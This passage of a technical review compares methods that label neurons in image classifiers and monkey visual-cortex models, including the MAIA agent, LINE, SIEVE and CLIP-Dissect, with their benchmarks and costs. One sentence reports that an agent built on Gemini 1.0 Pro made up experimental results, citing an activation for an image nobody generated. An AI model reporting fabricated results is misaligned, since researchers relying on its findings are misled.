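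Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with a reduced version that skips the language model's proposals and takes the best of ten ImageNet category names. The full version raises the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the MAD from 3.01 to 3.71, but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the reduced version has the higher correlation. The researchers attribute this to LINE's search target, which is closer to CoSy's measures than to correlation. For individual neurons, too, they found only a weak relationship between the CoSy scores of LINE's labels and the labels' correlations.

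The choice of measure can change which of two methods ranks higher. Describe-and-Dissect, another older method, captions cropped parts of the exemplars and has a language model summarise the captions. On all four convolutional networks in the LINE study, it had a lower AUC but a higher correlation than CLIP-Dissect. Its labels are often broad, such as "various perched creatures", and CoSy penalises broad labels much more heavily than narrow ones.

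## How accurate are the agent's labels?

In 2024 tests by its developers, Rott Shaham and colleagues, MAIA labelled neurons more accurately than MILAN did. It matched human experts on synthetic neurons, but the experts' labels helped people predict more accurately how real neurons respond to photographs. These tests used an early version of MAIA built on GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023. In an outside test in 2025, MAIA with a newer model scored below two simpler methods.

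### Building a neuron with a known label

Synthetic neurons are useful for checking labels because, unlike ordinary neurons, they come with a correct one. Descriptions written by people are a poor substitute for correct labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, compares several methods' labels with MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of 60,000 such descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected to train MILAN. Giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher than any of the methods, probably because the descriptions are noisy and people often disagree.

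A synthetic neuron combines two existing models. Grounding DINO takes an image and a short text and draws boxes around whatever fits the text, with a score for each box. Despite its name, it is a different model from DINO, the vision transformer whose neurons MAIA also labelled. SAM (Segment Anything) takes a box and marks the pixels of the object inside it. A synthetic neuron for "tail" processes an image in four steps:

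1. Grounding DINO draws boxes around possible tails, and the program discards those that score below a fixed threshold.
2. SAM outlines the object in each remaining box.
3. The program merges the outlines and enlarges them slightly, so that they resemble the masks from a trained network.
4. It returns the masked image, with Grounding DINO's score as the activation.

MAIA studies these neurons with its usual tools, but the exemplars come from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web.

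The developers used concepts from MILANNOTATIONS to build three types of neurons: single-concept (for example stripes, paws or pizza), polysemantic (a truck or a train) and conditional (a dog, but only with a leash). The paper reports a total of 85, but its printed list has 88 entries: 45 single-concept, 24 polysemantic and 19 conditional.

The conditional neurons are a fair test of whether an agent experiments, because the mask covers only the dog and doesn't show that the leash matters. When both of a polysemantic neuron's concepts appear in an image, its activation is the average of their scores. If a "dog or horse" neuron gives 0.8 for a dog and 0.6 for a horse, it gives 0.7 for a picture of both. Adding a horse to the picture of the dog therefore lowers the activation, even though the neuron responds to horses.

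Synthetic neurons can imitate only responses to simple things that Grounding DINO can find from text. The developers checked by hand that it could find every concept they used. They say synthetic neurons can't reproduce edge detection or responses to a visual similarity between different objects, such as the spoke-like pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres. The three types of synthetic neuron also have no suppressing features like those Hesse and colleagues found in real networks. A good result therefore shows that an agent can find a concept that has a name, but many real neurons may not respond to such a concept.

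### What the judges preferred

MAIA and MILAN labelled the synthetic neurons, and the human experts labelled a quarter of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the correct label and two descriptions from different sources, and chose the description that matched it better. For the label "tail", one pair was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten workers judged each comparison.

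| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA or experts | 53% |
| Experts or MILAN | 83% |

MAIA's lead over the experts is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison used roughly 210 choices, ten for each of about 21 neurons, so chance could shift the share by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The paper reports a margin of error of 0.1 points, which is implausibly narrow for so few choices.

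Judges chose the experts' labels over MAIA's 47% of the time, but the comparisons with MILAN suggest that the experts were better than MAIA. The odds of a judge choosing the experts over MILAN were 4.9 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for MAIA over MILAN. If each source had a fixed strength, like a chess player's rating, these odds would predict that judges choose the experts over MAIA 64% of the time. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest.

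MILAN lost both comparisons even though the concepts came from the descriptions it was trained on. But the judges decided only which description was closer to the correct label, so a description could win and still be wrong. For example, "fluffy and textured animal tails" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to every tail, but it is much closer than "circular objects and animals".

### Real neurons, layer by layer

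The real neurons came from ResNet-152, DINO and the image half of CLIP, with 100 from each. Rott Shaham and colleagues drew them at random within each layer but took more from later layers, where features are easier to interpret. They scored the labels with their predictive evaluation, which compares a neuron's average activation on generated images that match a label with its average on neutral images. The table shows the first average minus the second for ResNet-152:

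| Part of the network | Neurons | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 3.85 | 3.99 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Stage 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Stage 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Stage 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Stage 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.49 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes almost entirely from the network's last stage, and the two are nearly equal elsewhere. In the last stage, matching images average 7.10 and neutral images 1.74 with MAIA's labels. The corresponding averages are 5.41 and 2.04 with MILAN's labels, and 7.89 and 1.99 with the experts'.

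In stages 1 and 2, the two kinds of image activate the neurons about equally for every method, though with the experts' labels the neutral images activate them slightly more. Many neurons in these stages probably respond to edges and textures that occur in almost any picture. A neutral picture of a red bus would then activate them about as much as one that fits the label.

CLIP-Dissect does as well as MAIA on this network without running any experiments. Averaged over all 100 neurons, the difference between matching and neutral images is 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA. A later version of the paper added CLIP-Dissect without changing the other methods' numbers, so CLIP-Dissect's prompts were probably not in the pool from which GPT-4 chose the test images for the other methods, which makes the comparison less strict.

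The next table gives the same differences for the other two networks:

| Part of the network | Neurons | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, layer 1 | 5 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DINO, layer 3 | 5 | −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 1.64 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
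| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| CLIP, stage 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, stage 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| CLIP, stage 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, stage 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.39 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

MAIA clearly beats CLIP-Dissect only on DINO, mostly because of layer 9. That layer also accounts for more than four fifths of MAIA's average difference on DINO, so an average over the whole network is weak evidence about the other layers.

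The paper's averages for DINO contain errors. MAIA's printed average for neutral images is 0.54, but weighting the six layers by their number of neurons gives −0.22. The misprint makes MAIA look worse by reducing the difference between matching and neutral images from 2.15 to 1.39, barely above MILAN's 1.35. The experts' printed averages, 1.97 for matching images and −0.23 for neutral ones, are also inconsistent with their layer values. The same weighting gives 2.75 and −0.55, which would raise the experts' difference from 2.20 to 3.30.

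### How close does MAIA come to the experts?

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is often on par with the experts, but the results by layer are weak evidence for this. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons in each layer, so their result for the last stage of ResNet-152 is based on seven or eight neurons, while MAIA's is based on 30. Some of the difference between the two results may come from which neurons the experts labelled.

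Only one expert labelled each neuron, so nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete. The paper studies agents that explain what a model's components do in a particular task, but the warning also applies to neuron labels. An agent may therefore match the expert's label because it makes the same mistake, or differ from it and be right.

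The result also depends on how much weight each neuron gets. A plain average gives more weight to neurons with large activations, so the developers repeated the calculation for ResNet-152 and CLIP after dividing each neuron's activations by their 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of them exceed. They report the same trends as before. For ResNet-152, however, the difference between matching and neutral images was now twice as large for the experts (1.71) as for MAIA (0.85). For CLIP, the experts' difference (0.65) fell below both MAIA's (1.14) and MILAN's (0.76).

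A further experiment avoids several of these problems by using real photographs and the same 25 neurons per network for all three sources. Participants read a description of a neuron, such as one about hands interacting with weightlifting equipment, and tried to pick which of four sets of four ImageNet photographs activated it strongly. The other three sets were random. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Ten people did each task.

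| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The experts' descriptions were the most useful for all three networks, and MAIA's closed roughly 60% of the gap between MILAN's and the experts'. The margins of error are 4 to 6 percentage points, so only the experts' lead on DINO is clearly too large to be due to chance. Since the experts had the same tools and instructions as MAIA, the remaining gap probably comes from how they chose and interpreted their experiments.

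The participants only had to tell strong activations from ordinary ones. The developers chose this task because the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron strongly, which isn't enough to rank other images. With this task, people can still choose the right set using a description that is somewhat too narrow or too broad.

### An outside test with a newer model

Oikarinen and colleagues tested MAIA again in 2025, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V. They used it to label 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer. They then asked people which photographs fitted each label, and estimated how well these judgements correlated with the neuron's activations over the ImageNet validation set. Unlike the developers' tests, this measure also includes photographs that activate a neuron weakly or not at all.

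| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept. It beat MAIA on both networks, and so did CLIP-Dissect. The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.018, so the differences between MAIA and INVERT could be due to chance.

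MILAN had already been eliminated in a preliminary round, in which SigLIP, rather than people, judged the photographs. MILAN scored 0.092 on ResNet-50 and 0.019 on the transformer, compared with 0.140 and 0.150 for MAIA. The outside test therefore supports the developers' claim that MAIA is better than MILAN. But MILAN was a weak baseline, since five other methods also beat it on both networks.

Two of the testers, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The correlation measure also favours Linear Explanations, which chooses its concept to explain the whole range of activations, while MAIA is instructed to find what activates the neuron most. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to MAIA as a test of how well it follows its instructions. Correlation is still the more relevant measure for someone who wants to know what a neuron does on ordinary photographs.

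MAIA's first run also produced no label for about 20 of the transformer neurons, twice as many as for ResNet-50. Labelling the 100 transformer neurons cost about $116, including the repeat runs. *AnyBottle* first selects a handful of concepts and runs the agent only on those, because running it on thousands would be too expensive.

The agent's accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model. In 2024, the developers tried Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V, and it sometimes made up results. For example, after an experiment with a picture of a dog on grass, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat on grass, which nobody had generated. A year later, Oikarinen and colleagues tried three open models, which often wrote programs that didn't run.

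### Choosing neurons that don't depend on the background

The dog-breed experiment tests MAIA's judgements by using them. A classifier restricted to the 22 neurons that MAIA judged reliable reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the original network. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, describe the dataset, which they built to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. MAIA's developers used its easiest version with one typical background per breed:

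| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Jungle |

In one half of the training data, 97% of each breed's images showed that breed's usual background, and in the other half 87% did. The rest showed a beach. In the test, each breed appears only against another breed's usual background. A network that relied only on backgrounds would label every bulldog a Labrador and every Labrador a bulldog, so it would get every image wrong. The original network's accuracy of 73.1% therefore means that it already relied mostly on the dogs.

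Part of the improvement came before MAIA selected any neurons. To find the 50 most informative neurons, the developers fitted a classifier with a penalty on weight size that sets most weights to zero. A classifier based on these 50 neurons reached 77.9%, so MAIA's selection accounts for 5.8 of the 10.6 percentage points gained.

Using fewer neurons doesn't explain the rest. When the developers strengthened the penalty until only 22 neurons remained, accuracy fell to 75.7%.

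Choosing neurons by MILAN's labels helped much less. MILAN can't classify neurons as reliable or unreliable, so the developers hand-picked the 23 neurons whose captions mentioned dogs instead of backgrounds. A caption about dogs doesn't show whether the neuron responds to one breed or several, or whether it would respond to the same dog in a different setting, both of which MAIA could test.

The highest accuracy, 86.5%, came from a statistical method that selected 22 neurons using 320 images in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced. Comparing this with MAIA's 83.7% doesn't test neuron selection alone, because this classifier also learned its weights from the balanced images, while MAIA's learned them from images with misleading backgrounds. When the statistical method could choose how many neurons to keep, it kept 147 and reached 83.0%.

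For comparison, Lynch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same version of the dataset and reached 72.2% accuracy with ordinary training. Of five training methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading features, three reached between 82.9% and 84.2%, and two did worse than ordinary training. MAIA's selection is about as good as the best of these methods, although the two teams trained their networks differently.

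It is less clear how well the result would carry over to other data. MAIA's image generator is closely related to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated the dog images in this dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) also found that the best method on one dataset of this kind can do poorly on another.

The experiment also tests accuracy only indirectly. MAIA sorted neurons into "selective" and "spurious" instead of describing them, and nobody knows the correct answer for each of the 50. The classifier could do well even if MAIA sorted a few neurons wrongly, as long as the ones it kept were mostly reliable.

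### Searching for biases in ImageNet categories

MAIA's search for biases in ResNet-152's output categories is harder to assess. Its instructions suggested looking for biases related to gender, ethnicity, context and breed. Rott Shaham and colleagues show examples for a few categories but give no accuracy figure. They don't report how many of the biases also appear in photographs, or how many known biases MAIA missed. The results can therefore suggest which photographs to collect for a proper test, but they don't establish that a bias exists.

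Finding no bias is even weaker evidence, and MAIA's developers warn that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". MAIA found no bias for "flagpole", but its image generator has trouble drawing a flagpole without a flag. If every test image contained a flag, the agent could not have discovered that the network needs one to recognize a flagpole. Such a need is a realistic possibility, since DiffExplainer drew the US flag for the same category in another classifier.

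## Can a fixed procedure replace the agent?

A fixed procedure can probably replace the agent when the aim is a first label for every neuron in a layer. It runs the same steps in the same order for each neuron, and any language model involved only supplies a caption or a concept. An agent has the advantage in finding which feature of an image matters, because it can edit images and choose each test based on the last result. No published study seems to compare LINE or SIEVE, two fixed procedures from 2026, directly with an agent, so the evidence for each approach comes from separate tests.

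### From a single pass to a loop

Describe-and-Dissect, an older fixed procedure, makes a single pass. A language model condenses captions of the cropped exemplars into candidate labels, a text-to-image model draws images of each candidate, and the program chooses the label whose images rank highest by activation. It never uses the results to generate new candidates, so if every candidate is wrong, it still returns one of them.

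LINE (LLM-based Iterative Neuron Explanations) uses the results to propose new candidates. In the standard version described by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, average the neuron's activation over 50 photographs. Put the names of the five highest categories on a scoreboard, together with five names chosen at random.
2. Draw five images of each of the ten concepts with SDXL and replace the scores with the average activation on these images.
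3. Give the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, which proposes one new concept of one to three words.
4. Draw five images of the new concept, varying the camera angle and lighting, and add the concept and its score to the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Give the language model the three highest-scoring concepts and ask what they have in common. Score its answer in the same way.
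7. Return the concept with the highest score on the whole scoreboard.

The score of a concept t is

s(t) = (a(x₁) + a(x₂) + a(x₃) + a(x₄) + a(x₅)) / 5,

where x₁ to x₅ are its images and a is the neuron's activation.

The language model receives only concept names and their scores, never an image. It has to work out what the highest-scoring concepts have in common, and its instructions include examples of how to do this. In one, a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a Dalmatian all score highly, and the answer is "polka dots". This is why a small text model is enough. But if SDXL draws a concept badly, the language model gets only a low score and can't tell whether the image or the concept caused it.

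### The weightlifting neuron

The record for neuron 1255 shows what the loop adds. The neuron is in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes.

| Step | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| Start | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| Start | Six others, including a dog breed and chocolate sauce | 0.06 to 0.27 |
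| Round 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| Round 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| Round 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| Round 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| Round 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| Round 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| Round 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| Round 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Round 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| Round 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" isn't an ImageNet category, so a method limited to ImageNet category names would have chosen "pool table". The language model connected "pool table", "dumbbell" and "barbell" to exercise with weights and found a concept that scored much higher.

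Three of the ten rounds were wasted because the language model proposed concepts that were already on the scoreboard. The list of forbidden concepts it receives contains only its own earlier proposals, not the ten starting names. The repeats got exactly the same scores because LINE always generates the same pictures for the same concept.

People usually lift weights in gyms, and this network learned to recognise scenes, so the neuron in this trace may respond to the room instead of the activity. LINE never tested "gym", and it cannot remove the weights from a picture of one. It also did not establish why pool tables activate the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search focused on the highest-scoring idea and neglected others that might have shown the neuron to be polysemantic.

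LINE labelled another neuron, number 255 in the vision transformer DINOv3, "longhorned vehicle". CLIP-Dissect had labelled it "elk" and INVERT "antelope", while LINE's second-best concept was "canoe". The neuron may respond separately to horned animals and to boats. LINE's instructions encourage the language model to combine high-scoring concepts. This works for polka dots but can produce a nonsensical hybrid when a neuron responds to unrelated things, although "longhorned vehicle" still has an AUC of 0.95.

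### How LINE compares with other fixed methods

The table gives the average AUC, CoSy's comparison of generated images with control photographs, for LINE and three older methods. Each network's average is based on 100 neurons:

| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
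| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

LINE's lead in AUC is statistically significant on every network, though LINE benefits somewhat because the scoring method uses the same image generator. The comparison is unfair to Describe-and-Dissect, whose released code has a bug that affects cropping in transformers. Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.83 on the four convolutional networks alone.

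For 75% of neurons on average, LINE's best label was one of the ten ImageNet names on its starting list. The language model wrote the best label for the other 25%, and for up to 44% on a single network. Without the language model, LINE's average AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.82 for INVERT, which chooses from the same 1,000 names. INVERT chooses by activations on photographs, while LINE tests its shortlist on generated images, so much of LINE's lead comes from that test and from the shared generator rather than from the loop.

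The loop matters a great deal for the neurons whose labels it changes. If it raises the average AUC by 0.05 but changes only a quarter of the labels, their AUC must rise by about 0.20 on average.

The loop matters more when the starting list is poor. When Zaigrajew and colleagues removed 90% of the ImageNet names at random, the language model supplied up to 58% of the final labels, and the average AUC fell by no more than 0.06 on any network. In a separate test, they doubled the number of rounds to 20, and the best score rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, steadily until about the fifteenth, and hardly at all after that.

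Restricting each label to a single short concept may limit the method more than the search does. When the team joined the top three concepts on each scoreboard with "and", the average AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, but the correlation between the label and the neuron's activations over a whole dataset rose from 0.047 to 0.072. The increase in correlation suggests that the scoreboard includes weaker or secondary responses that the top concept leaves out. The longer labels were less readable, and some consisted of synonyms, so the team kept the single concept as its main method.

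### Comparison with optimised images

LINE's images can also substitute for activation maximisation. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared them with images from DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which use gradients to optimise a prompt. The team tested hidden neurons that matter for six ImageNet categories in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. LINE's images activated the neurons more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. LINE's images look cleaner, and the team attributes DiffExplainer's high activations partly to visual noise that people can't interpret.

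The labels are less convincing than the images. For five neurons that matter for the category "seat belt", DEXTER's words were "leg", "face", "field", "railway" and "park". LINE labelled three of the same neurons "car mirror", which is a more plausible cue. For the category "daisy", DEXTER gave "daisy" four times and "flower" once. LINE gave "daisy" only once, and its other labels were "sulphur-crested cockatoo", "ground beetle", "spiny" and "tick spider".

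Some of these odd labels may reflect a feature that the neuron does respond to. A sulphur-crested cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, so the neuron may respond to yellow next to white, which also appears in a daisy. An agent could test this by recolouring the bird. LINE's starting list consists of ImageNet categories, many of which are animals, so its best available description was the name of a bird.

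### What LINE costs

LINE draws five images for each of the ten starting concepts, ten proposals and one summary:

(10 + 10 + 1) × 5 = 105 images per neuron.

Covering the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 takes 215,040 images, or 105 per channel. On an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics chip, Zaigrajew and colleagues needed 7.2 hours for 50 neurons, or about 8.6 minutes each. At that rate, the whole stage would take 295 hours on one chip. Generating images accounts for 88% of the time, the language model's proposals for about 8%, and running the classifier for less than 1%.

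Reusing stored pictures could nearly halve the number of images generated. LINE always produces the same five pictures for a given starting name, such as "pool table", so 5,000 stored pictures would cover all 1,000 possible starting names. Drawing them anew for each neuron takes 102,400. With the other 112,640 pictures, the total would fall from 215,040 to at most 117,640.

LINE is simpler than an agent, but it would be only about a third cheaper. Labelling the same stage with MAIA would cost about $1,330 at the rate Oikarinen and colleagues paid, while LINE would cost about $885 if an H100 costs $3 an hour. MAIA also needs a graphics chip for its images, which would widen the gap, but an agent may need fewer images than LINE's 105. CLIP-Dissect takes only minutes and is far cheaper than either.

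### SIEVE discards labels that fail

LINE returns a label for every neuron, even if nothing on the scoreboard fits well. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that some neurons have no clear function and that labelling them is misleading. Their method, SIEVE, has four steps:

1. **Select.** Divide the neuron's 99th-percentile activation on a photograph dataset by its median activation. Keep the neuron only if the ratio is above a threshold, normally 10, and take the 20 photographs that activate it most.
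2. **Cluster.** Crop each photograph to the region with the highest activation and group similar crops. A neuron that responds to both dogs and cupcakes should produce two groups.
3. **Hypothesise.** Use CLIP to find the two concepts in a fixed vocabulary that best match each group.
4. **Verify.** Generate images of each concept and measure how often they activate the neuron strongly. Discard concepts that do poorly.

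The verification step uses the activation rate. If T is the value that only the top 1% of photographs exceed, then for a set of m generated images

activation rate = (number of generated images with a(x) > T) / m.

For neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, the exemplars suggested that it responds to either a "curly dense coat" or small round beards. Only the first hypothesis held up on new images, with an activation rate of 0.98 compared with 0.26 for the beards.

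The activation rate is stricter than the AUC. Suppose every image generated for a label activates the neuron more strongly than 97% of photographs do, but less strongly than the top 1%. The AUC is then at least 0.97, but the activation rate is 0. "Longhorned vehicle" may be such a case, because its images had an average activation of 0.85, below the neuron's 99th percentile of 1.03. Like the AUC, the activation rate can't show that a label is too narrow.

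### How much of SIEVE's lead comes from filtering

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.29%. CLIP-Dissect, with the same vocabulary, reached 57.91%, and Describe-and-Dissect reached 51.46%. But SIEVE discards every hypothesis that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average from the rest. Without this step, it scored 72.87%.

For example, if six hypotheses have activation rates of 10%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the average is 63%. Discarding the three below the average raises it to 90%, although none of the labels has changed. Ji and colleagues present the filter as part of SIEVE, so the other methods' scores are presumably unfiltered averages. If so, filtering accounts for 13.4 of the 28.4 percentage points by which SIEVE beats CLIP-Dissect. The selection step also contributes to the 72.87% by leaving out neurons without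 a clear preference.

Filtering is still useful because the remaining labels are less likely to be wrong, and no label can be better than a misleading one. But the paper doesn't report how many neurons and hypotheses SIEVE drops, so readers can't judge the trade-off. The filter and the final score also appear to use the same generated images, so some hypotheses may have survived by luck. Scoring the survivors on new images would show how much of the final score is due to luck.

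SIEVE has no clear lead over CLIP-Dissect in the output layer, where each neuron's correct label is its category name. Ji and colleagues used two language-based measures to score how close each label was in meaning to the category name. SIEVE scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect on both measures with a vocabulary of 3,000 common words (0.791 against 0.787, and 0.455 against 0.446), but slightly lower on both with the Broden concepts. SIEVE's large lead therefore appears only on the measure it uses to choose its labels.

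### A fixed procedure for monkey neurons

The same approach works for models of biological neurons. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, labelled 438 neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They had used recordings of these neurons from macaque monkeys looking at photographs to train a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts each neuron's response to any image. They included only neurons whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well.

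The procedure has five steps:

1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the digital twin. For each neuron, keep the 15 with the highest predicted responses and, if the neuron is active enough at rest for a drop to be visible, the 15 with the lowest.
2. Have Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro describe each photograph in enough detail for someone to recreate it.
3. Give Gemini the descriptions and ask it what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
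4. Have Gemini turn each answer into several prompts, which Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, draws.
5. Shift, rotate and resize the pictures to find the version with the strongest predicted effect, and compare it with the responses to the ImageNet photographs.

Gemini compares written descriptions instead of the photographs because vision-language models are unreliable at finding what many images have in common, especially when it is a simple property such as orientation. In step 5, the procedure searches for the best position because the hypotheses often describe the right feature but not where it should appear or how large it should be.

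The table gives the share of neurons for which the best generated picture passed a threshold. As a baseline, the team applied the same shifts, rotations and size changes to random photographs.

| Area | Hypothesis about | Threshold | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Excitation | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Excitation | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
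| V4 | Suppression | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Suppression | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Excitation | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Excitation | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppression | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Suppression | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The hypotheses contain information about the neurons, since moving and resizing random photographs has much less effect. Gemini also described V1 neurons as sensitive to edges at particular angles and to fine or coarse patterns. Neuroscientists had found this decades earlier, but Gemini's instructions didn't mention it. The main weakness was in suppressing V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images may suppress a V1 neuron, or that words and image generators can't specify such simple features precisely enough.

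These percentages are not comparable with SIEVE's activation rate. SIEVE's rate is the share of pictures that pass, while the monkey study counts a neuron as a success if its best picture passes. If each of ten pictures independently had a 25% chance of passing, at least one would pass for 94% of neurons. A high success rate in the monkey study therefore doesn't show that most pictures matching a description excite the neuron.

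The tests also ran on the digital twin rather than on the animals. The V4 twin is built on a ResNet-50 classifier, and all the models involved trained on data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet. The models may therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the monkey's brain. The comparison with random photographs rules this out as the whole explanation, but it can't show that the descriptions would hold for very different kinds of images.

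The monkey study uses no agent, although one of its researchers, Tamar Rott Shaham, led the work on MAIA. Gemini writes each hypothesis once and never revises it. The team chose a fixed sequence because it can cover thousands of neurons and gives reproducible results, but they call an agent "a natural and tractable next step". The researchers did some of an agent's work themselves by repeatedly improving the instructions for writing hypotheses on a small set of V4 neurons.

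### The case for fixed procedures

A fixed procedure makes results comparable across neurons, which is a stronger argument for it than its lower cost. LINE uses 21 concepts and 105 images for every neuron. An agent decides when to stop, so a poor label may mean either that the neuron is hard to describe or that the agent stopped too early.

A fixed procedure is also easier to inspect. LINE records each concept, its score, its pictures and the language model's reasoning in the same format, and Zaigrajew and colleagues advise auditors to report all the concepts and their scores instead of only the top one. MAIA saves its experiments too, but each one is a different program that someone has to read. But LINE's results aren't perfectly reproducible, because the language model's proposals involve chance.

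The language model has less to do in a fixed procedure. In the outside test, MAIA sometimes returned no label even with GPT-4o. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), another version of that study, reports that three smaller open models wrote programs that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts, and accepted only one image at a time. LINE avoids these problems because its software generates the images and records the activations, so the language model only has to write a few words.

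Newer models have weakened this argument. OpenMAIA now runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model of about the same size as LINE's text model.

### The case for agents

An agent can change one feature of an image and leave the rest as it is, while LINE and SIEVE generate a new image for every concept. For neuron 1255, an agent could take an image of someone lifting a barbell in a gym and replace the barbell with a broom, or replace the gym with a beach. These two edits would show whether the neuron depends on the barbell, the gym or both.

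The instructions for the agent in *AnyBottle* require this kind of test. A label such as "dog" is only a starting hypothesis, and the agent has to find out whether the activation depends on the outline, the texture, the colour, a single part or the background. It can remove the colour from an exemplar, blur its texture while keeping the outline, or crop it to one part. Li and colleagues also let SAIA use variables from earlier experiments, so it can return to a picture that gave a surprising result.

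A fixed procedure could also include image editing as an extra step. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this to check LINE's labels. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and had Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, remove whatever the label named. Removing the volcano from photographs for one neuron, and the steam train for another, lowered the activation to nearly zero. But someone had to inspect the results, because the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other things, and the edited photographs sometimes had a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself.

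A fixed edit also tests only the label as a whole. Suppose the label is "steam train" but the neuron responds to smoke. Removing the train would probably remove the smoke too, so the activation would fall and appear to confirm the label. To find the mistake, someone has to think of removing the smoke and keeping the train. A fixed procedure could include a list of common alternatives such as colour, texture and background, but it would probably miss smoke, which is specific to this label. Agents can think of such alternatives, which makes them useful if they also test them.

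### Using the agent only where it matters

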